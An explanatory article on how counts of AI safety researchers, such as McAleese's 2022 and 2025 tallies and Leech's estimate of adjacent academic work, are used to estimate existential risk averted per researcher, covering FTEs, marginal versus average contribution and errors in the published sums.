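# Counts of AI safety researchers and their use in estimates of risk averted per person

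## Why an estimate of one researcher's effect needs a headcount

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. Many people in the field are most concerned with existential risk, the possibility that such systems end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Someone considering joining or funding the field may want to know how much one researcher contributes to any reduction in existential risk that the field achieves.

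Nobody can observe how much one researcher lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe, because the catastrophe happens once or not at all. The usual method is therefore to guess how far the whole field lowers the risk, which is a judgement, and divide by the number of people in it. The headcount looks like a fact that somebody could establish, but published figures run from about 50 people for 2020 to between 1,100 and a few thousand for 2025, and the estimate per person depends on which figure is used.

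### Terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term existential risk in 2002. He later defined it, in *Existential Risk*, as a risk that Earth-originating intelligent life will die out prematurely or that its potential for a desirable future will be permanently and drastically destroyed. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* gives the philosopher Toby Ord's shorter definition of an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". A permanent worldwide tyranny would qualify under both definitions even if humans survived it. A forecast of human extinction alone therefore includes fewer outcomes than a forecast of existential catastrophe, and the two should not be added together without an adjustment.

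*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* (2023) uses simple models whose unit is the microdoom, an absolute reduction of one in a million in the probability of existential catastrophe. One percentage point is 10,000 microdooms. A fall in risk from 30% to 20% is an absolute reduction of 10 percentage points, or 100,000 microdooms, and a relative reduction of one third. The same relative reduction from a starting risk of 3% is only 10,000 microdooms. The starting risk also limits the total, so anyone who puts it at 3% cannot credit the field with more than 30,000 microdooms, however many people work in it.

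The headcount is the estimated number of people, or of full-time equivalents, working in a field at a given date. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full working time. Stephen McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, counted two people working 20 hours a week as one full-time researcher. Official statistics on research and development (R&D) also use FTEs. Statistics Finland's *R&D in full-time equivalents (FTE)* defines the measure as the time a person spends on R&D during one year of full-time work, including holidays. *Employed in R&D in FTE*, from the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, divides the hours spent on R&D by the hours conventionally worked in the period. Eurostat (2026), the European Union's statistical office, publishes R&D personnel both in FTE and as a "head count", which there means the number of people regardless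 of their hours. Counts of AI safety researchers do not always distinguish people from FTEs.

A researcher-year is one FTE working for one year. The headcount is the size of the field at a given moment, and a field of 1,000 FTE adds 1,000 researcher-years to the total every year.

Technical AI safety is empirical or theoretical research on making AI systems safe. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations of what a model can and will do. Governance and other non-technical work covers policy, strategy, forecasting and advocacy aimed at the risks of advanced AI. McAleese also classed "meta-level" work as non-technical, including his own count of researchers.

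The headcount also depends on how "researcher" is defined. Eurostat follows the Frascati Manual, the international handbook for R&D statistics, which defines researchers as professionals who create new knowledge or manage the projects that do. A wider category, R&D personnel, adds the technicians, administrators and clerical staff who directly serve those projects, but not canteen or security staff. AI safety has no such manual, and McAleese used "researcher" for anyone working on AI safety, including research engineers and analysts.

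### The division

If a field of 1,000 full-time people lowered existential risk from 30% to 20%, it would avert 100,000 microdooms, or an average of 100 per person. If the work took ten years and the field stayed the same size, it would take 10,000 researcher-years and avert an average of 10 microdooms in each.

Suppose a second estimator accepts the same 10 percentage points for the same field but counts 3,000 people. The average falls to about 33 microdooms per person and 3.3 per researcher-year. The risk, the research and the people doing it are the same in both estimates. The second estimator has only counted more of those people, perhaps including university groups or policy staff whom the first left out.

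*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, divides the field's estimated effect among its researchers. In its deliberately low version, the field has a 1% chance of lowering the risk by 1% through 20 years of research by 10,000 people. In its median version, the field has a 50% chance of lowering the risk by 5% through five years of research by 2,500 people. The results are about 40 years of life saved per year of work in the low version and about a million in the median one. The post treats the risk reductions as absolute, so they convert directly to microdooms. The low version comes to 100 microdooms for the whole field, 0.01 per researcher and 0.0005 per researcher-year. The median version comes to 25,000 for the field, 10 per researcher and 2 per researcher-year.

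The two results per researcher-year thus differ by a factor of 4,000. A factor of 250 comes from the guess about what the field achieves, a factor of 4 from the headcount and another factor of 4 from the number of years. The headcount is far from the largest uncertainty in such an estimate, but there is evidence about it, and an error in it changes the result by the same factor.

### Person, career and researcher-year

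"Per researcher" can mean per person now in the field, per career, or per researcher-year. In the hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, the effect is 100 microdooms per person now in the field and 10 microdooms per researcher-year. The effect per career depends on how long people stay in the field.

If all 1,000 researchers stay for the full ten years, each career averts 100 microdooms, the same as the figure per person. If people instead stay four years on average and are then replaced, the field still uses 10,000 researcher-years, but 2,500 people supply them, and each career averts 40 microdooms. The figure of 100 is then the average for a position filled throughout the decade, usually by several people in turn.

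The conversion is a multiplication:

effect per career = effect per researcher-year × length of the career in researcher-years

Part-time work enters through the last term. Someone who works half-time for ten years supplies five researcher-years and averts 50 microdooms on average.

Hazem Hassan's *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026) carried this conversion further. Hassan considered a student who graduates in 2029 and works for 3.6 years, until around 2033. He assumed that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most human intellectual work) arrives then and either makes further safety research unnecessary or brings disaster. To adjust for inexperience, Hassan used data on Norwegian university staff and rated the first two years at 0.3 of the field's average output and the next two at 0.7. The student therefore contributes 2 × 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.7, or about 1.7 quality-adjusted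 researcher-years, compared with roughly 15,000 for the whole field.

If the total is 100,000 microdooms, an invented figure, a share of 1.7 in 15,000 is worth about 11 microdooms. Without the adjustment for inexperience, the result would be 24. Hassan has since added a notice that the forecast cited for the arrival date does not exist and that other inputs are probably wrong too. The method of conversion is still valid, but the figure of 3.6 years may be wrong.

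A result per career also cannot be compared with a result per researcher-year without assuming a career length. Two estimators who agree on everything else will differ by a factor of ten if one assumes a 40-year career and the other a four-year one. If the field grows, multiplying today's headcount by the number of years undercounts researcher-years. A reader of *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* raised this objection to its models.

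### Average and marginal contribution

All the figures so far are averages. The average contribution is the field's total effect divided by the number of people in it. The marginal contribution is the effect of adding one more person to the field at its present size. The two are equal only if each additional person adds as much as those before. There is reason to doubt this, because the first people in a field can take the most promising problems, and later arrivals find more of the obvious work already done.

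To illustrate the difference, suppose the total effect grows with the square root of the headcount, so doubling the effect takes four times as many people. Suppose also that 1,000 people avert 100,000 microdooms, as before.

| Headcount | Total effect (microdooms) | Average contribution | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50,000 | 200 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 50 |
| 4,000 | 200,000 | 50 | 25 |

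On this curve, the marginal contribution is always half the average. More generally, if the total effect is proportional to the headcount raised to a power *b*, the marginal contribution is *b* times the average. When *b* = 1, the curve is a straight line and the two are equal.

Other curves produce a wider gap. Hassan assumed that each doubling of cumulative research effort removes 5% of the remaining risk. Starting from a risk of 30%, about eight doublings, for instance from some 40 researcher-years to 10,000, bring it down to 20%. The average over that stretch is 10 microdooms per researcher-year, as in the invented example, but the next researcher-year averts only about 1.5. Hassan took the 5% from a range that a forum commenter had suggested, and called it the parameter he was least confident in.

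A person choosing a career needs the marginal figure, because the choice is between a field of 1,000 people and one of 1,001, and the first 1,000 achieve the same in both cases. A funder who asks whether the whole field has been worth its cost needs the total or the average, because the alternative is no field at all. Dividing a total by a headcount gives the average, which is usually too high a figure to use in choosing a career. The headcount also matters for the marginal figure, because the value of one more researcher depends on how many there already are. McAleese gave this as the reason for making a count, since work at the margin is worth more in a neglected area.

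How steeply returns diminish is an open question. McAleese fitted Lotka's law, a standard formula for scientific productivity, to posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical AI safety research. Under that formula, twice as many contributors produce twice as many posts, so output per person does not fall. He added that more posts need not mean faster progress, and that extra people help most when a large problem can be split among separate teams. A very small field might gain more from its next member than from its average one if it still lacks a skill that the rest of its work depends on.

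Taking a job also may not add a person to the field. If the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good, the field has 1,000 people either way. Hassan multiplied the estimate by 30% to allow for this and described the figure as a judgement call. This reduces the marginal 50 microdooms in the table to 15. Safety research may also increase risk. One commenter on Hassan's post argued that much past safety research did harm because it made AI easier to commercialise and so sped up its development. The total risk averted, before dividing by headcount, has to be net of any such harm, and a newcomer's contribution could be negative even if the field's average is not.

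### Matching the people to the effect

Dividing the field's effect by a headcount is meaningful only if the headcount covers the people whose work produces that effect. This is easy to get wrong because the two numbers usually come from different places. One person guesses what "the field" achieves, with one idea of who belongs to it, and takes the headcount from someone who had a different idea.

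McAleese's rounded figures for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical researchers. An estimate of how much technical research lowers the risk should be divided by 300, or by 400 if it also includes the effect of laws, standards and agreements between governments. Dividing the combined effect by 300 overstates the average by a third, because it attributes the non-technical researchers' work to the technical researchers. Dividing the effect of technical work alone by 400 understates the technical average by a quarter.

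The rule applies to the purpose of the work as well as to job type. McAleese counted only work done to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and left out work on problems like the safety of self-driving cars. That count suits an estimate whose numerator is in microdooms. Commenters on *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* asked whether most AI safety researchers actually worked on product safety, and where governance and advocacy fitted in. The author replied that the field had around 2,000 people, and that readers who thought only 200 of them did anything worthwhile should adjust the estimate.

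Dividing the post's median effect of 25,000 microdooms among 200 people instead of the original 2,500 raises the average from 10 microdooms each to 125. But the 125 applies only to someone who knows they will be among the 200. A newcomer who is equally likely to end up in any of the 2,500 places has an 8% chance of being in that group, and 8% of 125 is 10. Narrowing the count therefore raises the estimate for the people it includes without making entry to the field more valuable for someone who can't tell whether they will be one of them.

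The headcount must also cover the same period as the estimate of risk averted. If the estimate includes everything the field will achieve by 2035, the headcount must include people who join before then, or today's researchers get credit for their successors' work. An estimator who switches from a narrow count to a broad one must also re-estimate the total risk averted. Someone who thought 300 specialists could lower the risk by 10 percentage points may well think that 3,000 people, most of them doing other kinds of work, could lower it by more. Keeping the 10 points and changing only the headcount assumes that the other 2,700 people add nothing.

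## Counts made by listing organisations and adding up their staff

Stephen McAleese estimated that 400 people worked on AI safety in September 2022 and 1,100 in September 2025. For both figures, he listed the organisations he knew of, estimated how many people at each one worked on AI safety, and added up the estimates. Each organisation has its own row, so readers who know a particular group can dispute its number, and many readers of his posts did. The people this method misses are mostly those whose employer is not on the list.

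### The count of September 2022

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, which covered only work on existential risk, McAleese ranked his sources by reliability. He most trusted web pages listing an organisation's researchers, then what people who worked there told him, then publication records, and lastly LinkedIn estimates of staff numbers. When he used publication records for DeepMind, he counted the different authors on papers tagged as safety research. For OpenAI, he decided himself which publications were about safety, then counted their authors.

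A count of authors can be too high or too low, because it gives a researcher who helped with one safety paper the same weight as a colleague who works only on safety, and it leaves out engineers who publish nothing. McAleese estimated that DeepMind and OpenAI each had 20 technical researchers, but his ranges were wide, at 5 to 60 for DeepMind and 5 to 50 for OpenAI. His ranges for small groups were much narrower. For example, he estimated that the non-profit Center for AI Safety had 10 people, with a range of 5 to 14.

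| 2022 count | Estimate | Sum of lower limits | Sum of upper limits | Rounded figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 277 | 99 | 558 | 300 |
| Non-technical | 86 | 41 | 203 | 100 |
| Total | 363 | 140 | 761 | 400 |

McAleese described the limits in each row as a 95% confidence interval and added up the row limits to get his overall ranges. This makes the overall ranges very wide, since the technical total could reach 558 only if almost every row were at its upper limit at once. If the errors in different rows are independent, some cancel out, and the same row limits give a technical range of roughly 200 to 375. But some errors, such as defining "researcher" too broadly, push every row in the same direction, so a reasonable range probably lies between these two. Neither range allows for organisations that McAleese did not know about.

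McAleese acknowledged that he had probably missed some organisations and that the true figures could be higher. He considered the non-technical figure less accurate because that work is harder to define and he had spent less time on it. Rounding raised the total from 363 to 400, which lowers any average per person by 9%. He added that a conservative order-of-magnitude figure for the whole field was still about 100.

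### The "Other" row and the readers' corrections

The largest row in the technical table is labelled "Other" and is not a single organisation. It contains 80 people, with a lower limit of 15 and an upper limit of 150, and makes up 29% of the technical total.

McAleese originally counted Alignment Forum authors as a separate group. A commenter pointed out that most of them were not independent. Among the most prominent authors that year, Paul Christiano worked at the Alignment Research Center and Eliezer Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Both organisations already had their own rows, so the table counted such people twice.

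In response, McAleese looked up everyone who had posted on the forum in about the previous six months and kept those who worked at none of the listed organisations. He also merged his separate "other" and "independent researchers" groups into one row, with a new estimate of 80 people. These included independent researchers, master's and PhD students, and participants in training programmes such as SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors.

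This removed the double counting that the commenter had found, but the size of the row is still hard to confirm. Elsewhere in the post, McAleese wrote that about 80 people had posted on the forum in the previous six months. If that was the total number of authors, the "Other" row could not also contain 80 after he had removed everyone with a listed employer. In his worked example, however, he treats the 80 as people with exactly one post. The formula he used there would give about 115 authors in total, which leaves about 35 for the listed organisations.

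The row also mixes people who do very different amounts of work. According to the same commenter, SERI MATS had about 31 fellows in the summer of 2022. A fellow who does research for only one summer contributes about a quarter of a researcher-year, but a count made that summer can include them as one full researcher. Multiplying that headcount by a number of years then overstates how much work was done.

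Readers also disputed the non-technical table, and one argued for a total of about 55 people instead of the 93 McAleese then had. The table listed 10 people at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and 5 at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, but the reader believed that neither had any full-time non-technical researchers. McAleese deleted both rows. He also lowered his estimates for the forecasting group Epoch AI and the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence from 10 to 4 each, and cut his upper limit for the Leverhulme Centre from 70 to 10.

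The reader had heard that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University, had well under 10 researchers focused on safety. McAleese kept his figure of 10 because he saw a core group of about 5 people there and 20 to 30 others. He had also found more than 20 publications from that year, about half of them on AI governance.

He also added people he had left out, including 8 at the research organisation Rethink Priorities and 5 at the funder Open Philanthropy, and a non-technical "Other" row of 10. For that row, he looked at the roughly 45 researchers who had labelled their Google Scholar profiles "AI governance" and found about 8 who worked at none of the organisations on his list. The additions offset most of the deletions, and the non-technical total ended at 86.

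McAleese used a later table in the post to model the field's past growth, but that table does not include all the corrections. It still has an Alignment Forum row of 50 and the older, higher figures for two other organisations. Its rows add up to 237 technical researchers instead of 277, so his growth curve and the headcount of 277 are based on different data.

### The count of September 2025

McAleese repeated the exercise three years later in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). His list of organisations was longer this time, partly because Ryan Kidd of MATS (formerly SERI MATS) shared data with him. He found others with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, a Google AI tool that searches the web and writes up its findings. He then visited the organisations' websites himself to estimate how many staff they had.

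McAleese described these steps only when readers asked in the comments. For each organisation, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn, the work it had produced and the people associated with that work. The final number was, in his words, "an intuitive guess". As first published, the post gave 645 FTE at 70 technical organisations, including 620 at organisations that were still active, and 489 FTE at 45 non-technical ones. He rounded these to 600 and 500.

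The 2025 tables have no lower or upper limits and no confidence ratings, so a reader cannot tell which rows come from a complete staff list and which are guesses about a company that doesn't publish one. The 2022 limits cannot be applied to the 2025 figures, because the list of organisations and the method of estimating staff had both changed.

The technical table also has no "Other" row. Two people, Stephen Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, have their own rows, and a few university groups are listed under their lead professor's name. Most other independent researchers do not appear unless they belong to a listed group. In 2022 the "Other" row made up more than a quarter of the technical total, and the named organisations came to 197. McAleese told a commenter that he might add such a category to the new count.

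The scope of the 2025 count is less clear than that of the 2022 count, in which McAleese included only efforts to reduce existential risk. In a reply under *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, he said he had included organisations that focus on the safety of artificial general intelligence or contribute significantly to it, along with governance and advocacy groups. When another commenter asked whether the count covered only risks from misaligned systems, McAleese answered that the technical organisations also worked on other risks, including misuse. The technical table lists five organisations under AI security, with 21 FTE in total.

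The non-technical table includes people who do little or no research. Nine of its rows are categorised as advocacy, including the campaign groups PauseAI (20 FTE) and ControlAI (10 FTE). These nine rows add up to 79 FTE, or 16% of the non-technical total. An estimate that divides by 1,100 therefore has to include the effect of campaigning in the total risk averted, and it gives an average per worker in the field rather than per researcher.

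### Errors in the sums

The figures in the post changed after publication. A reader noticed that the technical table listed Apart Research, an AI safety research organisation, twice, once with 10 FTE and once with 40, and wondered whether the larger number was for volunteers at its events. McAleese replied that the second row was a mistake and that he would remove it. The corrected table lists Apart Research once, with 30 FTE.

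| 2025 count | As first published | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Technical organisations, according to the text | 70 | 70 |
| Technical rows in the table | 70 | 69 |
| Technical FTE, according to the text | 645 | 629 |
| Technical FTE, sum of the rows | 649 | 629 |
| Active technical FTE, according to the text | 620 | 604 |
| Non-technical organisations, according to the text | 45 | 49 |
| Non-technical rows in the table | 45 | 45 |
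| Non-technical FTE, according to the text | 489 | 500 |
| Non-technical FTE, sum of the rows | 489 | 489 |

The lower technical figures, 629 and 604, are thus the later ones. They also match the table, whose 69 rows add up to 629, or 604 without the three groups that had closed by 2025. The first version's rows added up to 649, four more than its stated total. The corrected version still has the old figures of 70 organisations and 645 FTE beneath the technical table, and 70 organisations in the text, although the table has 69.

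The text of the corrected version has four more non-technical organisations and 11 more non-technical FTE than the printed table. McAleese had promised to add organisations that readers named, such as Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations, and these additions may explain the difference.

The corrections make little difference to an estimate of risk averted, since the active total fell only from 1,109 to 1,104, and both round to 1,100. However, the replacement of 10 and 40 by 30 shows how uncertain a single row can be. McAleese had put the same organisation at 4 people in 2022, and he did not explain how he arrived at any of the later figures.

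### The largest technical rows

Four large organisations account for 180 FTE, about a sixth of the total across the two tables. The technical table lists 50 FTE at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, and 40 at the AI company Anthropic. The non-technical table lists 50 at the European AI Office and 40 at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

The concentration is greater among the technical organisations. Six of the 66 active rows account for 210 of the 604 FTE, or 35%, while the 38 rows with five people or fewer account for 128. Missing ten groups of three people would lower the technical total by 30, but a mistake about one big organisation could change it by more.

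McAleese counted 50 technical and 25 governance FTE at the AI Security Institute (AISI). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* includes the institute's own figures of about 250 employees, about 90 of them technical staff, for August 2025, one month before McAleese's count. The institute later reported more than 100 technical staff on its website.

The lower number could still be right if only part of the institute's technical work belongs in the count. The institute researches alignment and the control of AI systems, but also cyber attacks, AI's influence on people's views, and society's resilience as AI spreads. However, McAleese did not say that he had excluded anyone for working on these other topics, and his technical table includes AI security companies, so 90 seems closer than 50 by his apparent standard.

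The 2025 table lists 10 FTE for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. A commenter who works there called this a major undercount and estimated 18, after allowing for people on its website who do not work on AI safety. In 2022 McAleese entered 25. He had found 40 people on the centre's website, but 21 were graduate students and 11 were interns, and he doubted that all of them worked there full-time. Much of the difference between these figures may come from how each person counted students.

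Figures for the AI companies are harder to check because their safety staff work alongside much larger numbers of other employees. McAleese estimated that Anthropic had 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, for a total of 85. One reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, and another was surprised that the figures for Google DeepMind and Anthropic were so low. McAleese replied that he had included teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, relying partly on the companies' research agendas and publications. He accepted that he might have underestimated the numbers at fast-growing companies, and that many other employees might sometimes work on safety.

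An estimate from March 2026 is much higher. Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that the people responsible for making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to *Safety's rounding error*, an unsigned summary of the column by Mentat, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

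The figure of 373 is not a straightforward correction of 85, because it is second-hand, dates from six months later, and comes from a count that the summary itself criticises for leaving "safety" undefined. A company's safety staff can include people who moderate content or protect users of existing products, and their work may have little to do with existential risk. Still, the gap is so wide that six months of hiring is unlikely to explain most of it. Either McAleese's figures for the companies are much too low, or the two counts cover different kinds of work.

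Using 90 for AISI, 18 for CHAI and 40 for Google DeepMind raises the technical total from 604 to 662, or by about 10%. Replacing all the company rows with Olson's 373, while keeping the higher figures for AISI and CHAI, raises it to 940. If 940 were right, a per-person average based on 604 people would be 56% too high.

### Organisations that only partly work on AI safety

In the non-technical table, the larger risk is counting too many people. Many of its organisations deal with AI policy or ethics in general, and only some of their staff work on the dangers of advanced AI. McAleese guessed that fraction for each organisation.

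The Leverhulme Centre has 25 FTE in the 2025 table and 4 in the final version of the 2022 table. A commenter who works there wrote that the centre's research ranges very broadly across governance, ethics and the humanities, and that perhaps a quarter of it was relevant. That would mean about 6 FTE. The commenter expected the same problem at other broad organisations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute on data and AI, which has 15 FTE in the 2025 table. McAleese replied that he might have overestimated in some cases and could lower the Leverhulme figure, but the corrected table still lists 25.

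This row rose by 21 between the two counts. By the staff member's estimate, only about 2 of the 21 were additional people working on risks from advanced AI, so most of the increase would come from McAleese counting a larger part of the same centre.

McAleese's figure of 50 for the European AI Office, which helps to enforce the European Union's AI Act, is more plausible. The European Commission's *European AI Office* gives a staff of more than 125 in six units, only one of which is for AI safety. McAleese's figure is rightly well below the full staff, since other units deal with robotics, innovation and health.

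A later figure suggests that 50 is about right. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* (Pisonero Hernández, 2026) reports that the Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit. The unit may have been smaller in September 2025, when, according to Transformer, it still had no head, but some staff in the regulation and compliance unit also do relevant work.

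The European AI Office's place in the non-technical table is more doubtful. Most members of its safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, but much of the unit's work is regulation, so the right table depends on whether staff are classified by their training or by the purpose of their job. McAleese split AISI between the two tables but put the whole European AI Office in the non-technical one. This choice affects calculations that use the figure of 600 for technical work, but not those that use the combined 1,100.

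The tables also cover companies unevenly. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are in both tables, with 10 non-technical FTE each, while Anthropic is only in the technical table and xAI is in neither. The Leverhulme staff member had noticed this kind of inconsistency and could see a reason to include all the leading companies or none of them. McAleese agreed to add more of them to the non-technical list.

### People and groups missing from the list

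Several readers thought the 2025 count was too low overall. One argued this from McAleese's changes to his figures for earlier years. His 2022 post gave fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016, and his 2025 post gave more than 100 for the same year. The reader reasoned that if each new count includes people who were missed before despite having been in the field for years, the latest count must also be missing people. Based on the size of past revisions, the reader suggested that the true number was 50 to 100% higher than the count, or about 900 to 1,200 technical FTE instead of 604.

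McAleese agreed that the longer list was one possible reason for the higher figures, but he gave another that weakens the argument. In 2022 he had assumed that each organisation grew steadily from its founding to its present size, but in 2025 he assumed that it had always been its present size. His 2025 figures therefore include 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. This assumption raises the figures for past years but does not imply that the present figure leaves anyone out, so the revisions cannot support an estimate as high as 50 to 100% unless they are corrected for it.

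More direct evidence that the list is incomplete comes from the CHAI researcher, who noted that many Chinese groups were missing from the technical table, including some that explicitly describe their work as AI safety. The only row that names a Chinese institution is Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 FTE. The researcher also suggested that American university initiatives on "responsible AI" might belong in the count, depending on the definition of AI safety, and asked McAleese to publish his criteria.

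The commenter's main objection was that McAleese had counted people who work at AI safety organisations rather than people who work on AI safety. Including staff of these organisations who do other work makes the total too high. But the commenter expected the count to be too low overall, because much safety research takes place in organisations that do not call themselves AI safety organisations, especially universities.

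McAleese accepted this and described his total as a proxy for the size of the field. He gave the example of someone who studies large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and splits their time between new alignment methods and ordinary performance tests. His count would leave this person out entirely, even if half of their work was on AI safety. The commenter replied that the count also misses researchers who work on safety more or less full-time but do not describe themselves that way or belong to a listed organisation.

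## Counts that include academic work done for other reasons

Gavin Leech argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) that adjacent work, which academics do for other reasons, contributed at least as much to AI safety as the self-described field did, to within an order of magnitude. He was a PhD student at the time and declared this as a conflict of interest.

Leech was responding to figures such as the 2017 estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that fewer than 100 people worldwide worked on making AI safe. Estimates of spending had a similar gap. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* says it is much harder to assess the relevance of mainstream computer science research and to get budget data for it. Anyone who leaves it out for those reasons in effect values it at zero.

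Leech argued that some research on making AI more capable also makes present systems safer. Robustness research, for example, stops a system from failing when its input is noisy, which both its users and safety researchers want. He also argued that some research on the safety of present systems will help people control artificial general intelligence (AGI). His main example was transparency, which means finding out a trained system's goals and properties. Transparency was a core part of 6 of the 11 alignment proposals that the researcher Evan Hubinger had recently summarised.

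The argument rests only on what Leech called the weak form of the "mid-term safety hypothesis", that at least some work on current systems will transfer to the alignment of AGI. This is easy to accept, but a headcount also requires an estimate of how much work transfers, and the weak form sets no lower limit on that amount.

### The model

Leech started from a rough estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. He wanted a lower bound, so he ignored other disciplines and all research in industry. He also left out university centres such as CHAI, which he had already placed in the self-described field. He then estimated the share of academic AI work that is relevant to controlling AGI:

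relevant share = C × CS × SL + S × SL

- C is the share of AI work that aims to make systems more capable.
- S is the share of AI work on short-term safety, meaning the safety of present systems.
- CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety.
- SL is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety, meaning the control of AGI.

As an invented example, suppose that 100,000 academics work on AI, that C is 80%, S is 5%, CS is 10% and SL is 20%. Capabilities research then contributes 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1.6% of the total, and short-term safety research contributes 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%. The relevant share is 2.6%, equivalent to 2,600 academics.

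In this example, 1,600 of the 2,600 come from research that aims to make AI more capable. The formula counts the safety benefit of that research but subtracts nothing for any danger from more capable systems. Leech acknowledged that he had hardly considered the possible harms of academic work. One reader of his post thought that most academic AI research was neutral or favoured capabilities over safety. If so, some of the 1,600 should count as zero or as a negative number.

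The result is an amount of work, not a number of people. The 2,600 could be 2,600 academics who spend all their research time on relevant problems, or 26,000 who each spend a tenth of it. Academics also teach and do administrative work, so the figure still has to be converted to FTE of research. If they spend half their time on research, the 2,600 becomes 1,300 FTE.

### The discount

Leech assumed that adjacent academic work is 80% less effective per unit than work aimed explicitly at AGI. The 2,600 academics in the example are therefore equivalent to 520 direct researchers.

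He thought some discount was fair because academics face heavy paperwork and pressure to publish quickly and conform. AI safety also had no settled methods, so ordinary science might make little progress on it. But he called the 80% discount very high and said he had chosen it for the sake of argument. He ignored the advantages of universities, which include more senior researchers to train newcomers, influence on policy and access to government funding.

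Leech found 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, and knew of 37 among them who worked full-time on safety. A review of the safety research published in 2019 covered about 110 AI researchers. Even after the discount, adjacent work in the invented example would be worth almost five times as much as the work of those 110 people.

Other values of SL and the discount give very different results. The table changes only these two inputs. It keeps 100,000 academics and the same values for C, S and CS, so that 13% of the work bears on the safety of present systems. The discounts of 10% and 98% come from a reader of the post, who suggested that research might be only 10% less useful when the researcher does not know about existential risk from AI, but would not have been too surprised by 98%.

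| SL (overlap with long-term safety) | Relevant academics | Direct equivalents, 10% discount | Direct equivalents, 80% discount | Direct equivalents, 98% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 117 | 26 | 3 |
| 5% | 650 | 585 | 130 | 13 |
| 20% | 2,600 | 2,340 | 520 | 52 |
| 50% | 6,500 | 5,850 | 1,300 | 130 |

The results range from about 3 to 5,850. By contrast, raising the number of academics from 84,000 to 103,000, the bottom and top of Leech's range, increases the result by only 23%. Lowering CS from 10% to 1%, with SL at 20% and the discount at 80%, reduces the direct equivalents from 520 to 232.

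An overlap of 5% with an 80% discount gives a total of 130, and so does an overlap of 50% with a 98% discount. Two people can therefore agree on the total while disagreeing about both inputs. Leech used the overlap percentages to account for most academics not trying to solve the problem of controlling AGI, though he doubted that this was the right way to do it. Anyone who chooses a low overlap for that reason and also raises the discount for it will apply the same penalty twice and undercount.

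Leech warned that a sliding discount would be a mistake if short-term and long-term safety were separate problems, because the overlap would then be close to zero and the size of academia would not matter. He had high confidence that academics made a notable contribution but low confidence in his particular estimates, and wrote that readers should not trust his model's averages. He later judged that the numbers were wrong but that the argument was sound.

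Hilton (2023) adapted the method for 80,000 Hours in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, and the 90% confidence interval for technical work still ran from 125 to 1,848 full-time equivalents.

### The dispute over adjacent work

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris commented on Leech's post that alignment probably needs "really focused attention". He expected that people trying to do something else would seldom help much with some of the core problems. He gave Leech's view of the relative contributions a probability of about 30%, but thought a larger discount was more likely to be right.

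Shlegeris suggested estimating the two contributions directly and calculating the discount from those estimates. He guessed that the self-described field did about 70% of the work, weighted by value, and took this to imply a discount much greater than 80%.

Shlegeris's 70% supports a discount larger than the 80% Leech assumed only if there is a lot of relevant academic work. If 110 direct researchers produce 70% of the value, adjacent work produces the other 30% and is worth as much as 47 direct researchers. Spread over the 2,600 relevant academics in the invented example, this makes each academic worth about 2% of a direct researcher, a discount of 98%. If there are only about 240 relevant academics, the discount is 80%.

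The two also disagreed about examples. Leech had listed academic ideas that had proved useful for alignment, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a goal from observed behaviour, and adversarial training, in which a system learns from inputs designed to make it fail. Shlegeris counted nine contributions on the list over two decades. He pointed out that Leech had also named two from the self-described field in 2019 alone that seemed more significant, which did not fit the claim that academia and the self-described field were about equally productive.

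Leech answered that his list was not systematic and that he had just come across these contributions. He took being able to think of nine, with what he called a shallow knowledge of AI, as a sign that there were many more. This is weak evidence, because the contributions that come to mind first are likely to be the best known, and the rest may be worth much less.

Leech accepted Shlegeris's more basic point. He had used headcount because it was relatively easy to obtain, and he agreed that weighting the work by value was clearly better. He asked whether anyone knew of a review of contributions to alignment that would make this possible. He said the disagreement also came from different views on how well general AI research skills transfer to alignment. His model had assumed that they transfer fairly well, while Shlegeris thought that most academic supervisors of safety research had little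 useful to say about long-term alignment.

Another commenter accepted that academic work overlaps with safety but doubted that this made the field less neglected in any useful sense. Zoologists and other academics who study animals produce findings relevant to animal welfare, but few people would conclude that animal welfare gets plenty of attention. Someone comparing AI safety with other causes would have to count adjacent work for all of them. The objection is weaker for estimates of risk averted per person, because they concern only one field.

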